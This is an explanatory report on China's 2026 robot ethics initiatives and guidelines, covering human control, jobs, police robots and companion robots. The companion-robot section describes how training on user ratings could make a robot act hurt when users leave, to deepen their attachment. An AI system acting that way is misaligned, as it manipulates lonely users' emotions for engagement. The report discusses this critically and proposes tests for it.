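Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, attends the WRC nearly every year. He told Li (2026), in *Robotics Wows the World at WRC 2026*, that China and the United States could cooperate more on robotics, for example on standards, despite the differences between their markets. The timing was difficult because the US Federal Communications Commission had moved three weeks before the conference to bar new foreign-made humanoids on national security grounds. Burnstein said the restrictions were not aimed only at China, according to Global Times' *From the stage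 to the shop floor* (2026).

Cooperation on physical safety still looks possible. A falling robot does the same damage in the United States as in China, and engineers from both countries can agree on a test for falls within ISO without either government changing its trade policy. Shared security tests will be much harder to arrange, because each country would have to let the other's engineers try to break into its robots.

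## The 2026 initiative on robots for good

The WRC's hosts, CIE and WRCO, issued the "Development Initiative on Intelligent Robots for the Positive and for Good" with 268 international institutions and companies at the opening of the 2026 conference on 19 August. MIIT published its draft guideline on standards six days later.

*已闭幕的世界机器人大会，释放了哪些信号？* ("What signals did the World Robot Conference send?"; Zhang and Li, 2026) gives the fullest press summary of the initiative, covering two passages. In the first, the signatories make people's well-being their goal, with the safety of society and respect for individuals' rights and interests as preconditions. They want to promote ethical norms and safety standards through broad participation and internationally recognised mechanisms, so that robots always develop in a way that benefits human civilisation. The second passage, on industry, calls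 for companies, universities and users to work closely together, for an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory" environment for innovation, and for putting new technology into production.

Taken literally, "precondition" means that a company should not sell a robot until it has shown that the robot is safe. But the two passages don't specify who would judge this or what evidence a company would need. The closest thing to a duty in them is the promise to promote norms and standards. They contain no deadline, no requirement to report accidents and no penalty, not even removal from the list of signatories.

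Neither Zhang and Li nor the city government names the 268 co-signatories. A family choosing a robot would need the names to check whether its maker had signed, and would still learn nothing about the robot itself.

CIE is at least well placed to keep its promise to promote work on standards. MIIT's plan for its humanoid standards committee gave CIE the secretariat, and the committee's tasks include safety standards and early work on ethics standards.

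### Wording from 2023

Much of the first passage comes almost word for word from the Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The drafters replaced "artificial intelligence" with "intelligent robots" and "the common well-being of humanity" with "people's well-being". They also changed the rights and interests of humanity to those of individuals, which is a small improvement because robots injure individuals.

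The borrowing suggests that the organisers wanted to stay close to existing policy. It also explains why the text is so general. The passages could apply equally well to chatbots, and they don't mention falls, grip force, remote operators or cameras in bedrooms.

The published passages do not include two points from the 2023 text that matter a great deal for robots. One is that AI should always remain under human control. The other is that countries, especially major powers, should be cautious and responsible in developing and using military AI.

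The phrase about a non-discriminatory environment has more to do with trade. Chinese officials often use such language when they object to foreign restrictions on technology, and the US had recently moved against foreign-made humanoids.

### The opening speeches

Sun and Hua (2026) report in *人机共生启新程 产需共融向未来* ("Human-robot coexistence begins a new journey") that CIE's president, Xu Xiaolan, presented the initiative at the ceremony as one of the conference's results. Vice minister Xin Guobin said MIIT would coordinate technical research, support for the industry, new uses for robots and "safety governance". Xin also spoke of balancing efficiency with employment. He Junke of CAST asked for international cooperation on technical standards and the ethics of science.

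Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, called for "safe, controllable" robotics. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" can mean either that people can control a machine or that China does not depend on foreign suppliers for it. A robot built entirely from Chinese parts could be controllable in the second sense and still fail to stop on command.

Andrés Kecskeméthy of IFToMM, the international federation for the science of mechanisms and machines, said the safety rules, ethics and standards for robots were unfinished.

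### Jobs

Zhang Hong, a roboticist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, went further than Xin on employment, telling the main forum that governance has to prevent physical injuries but should also deal with lost jobs and the exclusion of old people and those on low incomes. According to Zhang and Li, government policy and social security should minimize this harm. The public would then bear much of the cost, rather than the companies that sell the robots or save on wages by using them.

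The published passages of the initiative do not mention jobs directly. They refer to people's well-being (*minsheng*), a term that often includes employment in official Chinese usage, so the signatories could argue that they have covered the subject. But the term does not specify whether employers must offer warehouse workers retraining before robots take over their shifts. Labour law is more useful to those workers. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, arbitrators found that a company had unlawfully dismissed a man whose map-data work it had handed to AI.

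The press accounts of the conference give no estimate of how many jobs robots will replace, although the organisers give detailed counts of robots. At the ceremony, Yin said Beijing was putting 354 robot products to use in 289 kinds of setting, in areas such as manufacturing, health care and city services.

CIE and WRCO could easily collect some of the missing figures through the planned free robot trials. Zhang and Li describe feedback from the trials as a way to improve the products, but the organisers could also ask each workplace how many people did the job before the trial and what those people are doing a year later. This would not protect anyone's job, but Xin's ministry can hardly balance efficiency against employment without data on both.

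### Who can stop the robot

Human control of autonomous robots was discussed at the main forum in terms of "red lines". Liang Zheng, a professor of public management at Tsinghua University, argued that engineering measurements alone should not determine what robots may do. In Liang's view, society has to agree on the limits, which then have to be enforced through standards, tests and laws, and by companies.

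If a man with dementia tries to leave his flat at three in the morning, a home robot could let him go, call his daughter, lock the door or hold his arm. An engineer can measure how gently the robot holds him, but whether it may hold him at all is a question for the family, doctors and the law. Zhang and Li's account of Liang's talk includes no specific red line for such cases.

More specific guidance came from outside the WRC three months later, when China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for developing intelligent robots on 30 November 2026. Under the guidelines, Xinhua reports, people must be able to intervene in a robot's decisions and have final control over them. Developers should provide a way for a person to take over, and to pause, adjust or end what the robot is doing.

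According to Liu Yin (2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* ("Release robots' potential for innovation, hold the line on human safety"), developers of highly autonomous robots that keep learning should specify which decisions the robot may make alone and when a person must confirm a decision, and should reassess the risks after a major update.

Gong Ke, who chaired the WRC's governance panels in 2023 and 2024, sits on the national ethics subcommittee that wrote the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding either, since the subcommittee issued them for researchers' reference, according to People's Daily. But an ethics reviewer can turn them into questions for a developer, which is hard to do with the published passages of the initiative.

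Even a right to stop the robot requires design decisions. If someone presses stop while a care robot is lifting a woman out of bed, the robot would have to lower her before stopping. The developer also has to decide who gets the button. Li Tao of Nankai University told Liu Yin that supervision means a real ability to understand, judge and intervene. By that measure, a stop button the woman cannot reach doesn't count as supervision, and neither does an operator who is watching 20 other robots.

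### Companions that learn to be missed

Companion robots were already a highlight of the 2025 exhibition. Liu Yingnan (2025) explained that the robots continually build a profile of the user from personal data, which lets them start conversations, and that they choose a facial expression to suit the mood they detect.

On 30 June 2026, the Shenzhen company UBTECH launched the U1, a series of full-size, lifelike humanoids with an AI model for long-term companionship. Prices range from 119,800 yuan for a half-body version to 990,000 yuan for the top male model, according to Gasgoo's *Saying Goodbye to "Unregulated Growth," Robot Branch Issues Proposal*. UBTECH reported more than 13,361 orders since early June. Even at the lowest price, these orders would be worth 1.6 billion yuan, though some buyers may cancel.

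UBTECH claims that the U1 recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90 percent accuracy. At 90 percent, it would make five mistakes if it judged its owner's mood 50 times in an evening. Most would only be awkward, but a robot that mistakes fear for excitement might keep hugging someone who wants to be let go.

Industry associations responded within days. On 4 July, the China Machinery Industry Federation and a humanoid robot association issued a joint initiative on emotional companions (Yicai, 2026). The signatories want companies to apply safety and ethical requirements to design, research, advertising and use, protect personal information and prevent injuries. Gasgoo attributes a proposal with nearly the same slogan to the federation's Robot Branch, so the two texts are probably identical or closely related.

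According to IT Home (2026), CIE, the WRC's organiser, co-founded the humanoid association under MIIT's guidance during the 2023 WRC. The association had endorsed a text about one risky product six weeks before CIE released its broader initiative.

UBTECH said the same night that it fully agreed with the proposal and promised to apply it from research through to sales. Gasgoo's account of the reply includes no specific change to the U1. The robot processes data locally first and lets users manage their own data, which reduces the risk of leaks but does not address emotional dependence.

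Tao and Wang (2026) reported that the Beijing humanoid centre also pledged support on 4 July. The centre added that the basic mission of humanoids was to serve as high-end equipment for advanced manufacturing. It makes humanoids itself, so this remark may have been partly aimed at a competitor.

Dependence is the hardest of these problems. In *情感陪伴机器人* ("Emotional companion robots"), Li Yanjie (2026) warns that very human-like designs can encourage irrational attachment, and that old people and children are especially at risk. Li also warns that companion robots collect their owners' most private thoughts. Li welcomed the July initiative as a complement to state rules on human-like AI services, which were about to take effect.

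The November guidelines deal with attachment most directly. Developers may not optimise a robot for longer use or stronger attachment, and they must give users a way to end the relationship. A reviewer could check compliance with the first rule by looking at what the developer trains the model to increase. Training it to increase minutes of conversation per day, for example, would break the rule.

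A model can also learn the same behaviour indirectly. If lonely users give higher ratings to a robot that looks hurt when they leave, training on those ratings will produce a robot that looks hurt. A reviewer should therefore also say goodbye to the robot a few hundred times and record what it does.

Shanghai announced in July that it would provide up to 20 million yuan to support AI devices such as companion robots, according to China Electronics News. The city could make the money conditional on such a test.

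### Police, patrols and soldiers

One booth at the 2026 exhibition had more than 30 screens showing live feeds of robots at work in different Chinese cities. One robot stood at a junction in a traffic-police uniform and another was on patrol, according to Global Times.

The uniform raises a practical problem because China's Road Traffic Safety Law recognises traffic lights, signs, road markings and the directions of police officers, and a robot is none of these. If it waves a driver through a red light, the driver can't be sure whether to obey. The designers can avoid the conflict by linking the robot to the lights, but then it is a moving traffic signal whose uniform implies an authority it does not have.

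Patrol robots affect people who never chose to deal with them. Someone crossing a square cannot easily tell whether the robot is recording, whether it recognises faces, how long the police keep the video or where to complain. The initiative's clause on individuals' rights and interests ought to apply to these robots, but the published passages do not cover any of these points. The plan for MIIT's committee includes standards for security patrols, which could at least require a visible sign and a fixed date for deleting the footage.

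Military use is a harder subject for the WRC. Most governments regard defending their country as good, so the phrase "for good" does not settle whether a robot may serve in an army. Reuters reported in September 2026 on the Chinese military's interest in humanoids, and in May 2024 Chinese troops displayed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back during an exercise in Cambodia. An army could also use humanoids to carry supplies or clear mines, which many people who oppose armed robots would accept.

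Robot makers have been more specific about weapons in the past. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. That pledge is voluntary too, and it can't stop a buyer from mounting a gun later. But a signatory that sold an armed robot would clearly have broken it, while it would be much harder to show that a company had failed to benefit human civilisation.

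### A town as a test site

At the 2026 conference, the development area published its plan for a "Beijing Robot Domain", which includes a pioneering zone of 12 square kilometres. Beijing Municipal Government says the zone will support companies in research, manufacturing, application and safety, but gives no details of the safety support.

Li Quan, a deputy head of the area's administration, told the conference that robot uses tested in a smaller park would spread across all of Yizhuang. Li wants a "city-level test ground" for embodied AI, according to Sun and Hua. Unlike visitors to a robot exhibition, residents running errands in Yizhuang have not chosen to be near the machines.

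The administration is better placed than CIE to impose conditions because it controls many of the sites. It could limit the speed and weight of robots on pavements, publish a contact number and keep a public record of accidents. Beijing already imposes similar conditions on driverless cars, which must go through stages of testing before carrying paying passengers. A 70-kilogram humanoid is less dangerous than a car, but it also enters indoor spaces such as lifts and kitchens.

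### Why the text is so broad

The initiative was one of four Chinese texts on robots and ethics in the second half of 2026. The fourth is a set of global guidelines on industrial embodied AI, which participants at Shanghai's World AI Conference began drafting in July, according to China Daily's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). The guidelines' topics include "functional safety", which means ensuring that protective functions still work when something breaks. For example, a robot arm should stop safely even if a sensor fails, which a laboratory can test by unplugging the sensor.

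| Text | Date in 2026 | Robots covered | Most specific point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint initiative on companions | 4 July | Emotional companion humanoids | Apply safety and ethics to advertising as well as design |
| Shanghai guidelines | Drafting began 17 July | Industrial robots | Functional safety, as a topic |
| WRC initiative | 19 August | All intelligent robots | Promote ethical norms and safety standards |
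| National ethics guidelines | 30 November | Intelligent robots in development | People can pause or stop the robot |

Critics of such texts can point to UBTECH, which accepted the July proposal in full within hours while taking orders for the product that prompted it. The proposal therefore probably required little of the company.

The organisers can reasonably defend setting broad principles first and standards later. Companies and institutions from many countries work under different laws, and a detailed text would have attracted far fewer than 268 of them. The risks are also hard to foresee, as Zhang and Li write, and a rule for today's robots may not fit those of 2028. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in Shanghai that technical indicators need adjusting as systems evolve.

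This defence works for rules about design but not for rules about reporting, because a company can disclose that its robot broke someone's wrist without predicting how robots will develop. The 268 signatories could have promised to publicly report every serious injury within a month, and they would not have to rewrite that promise each time the AI model changed.
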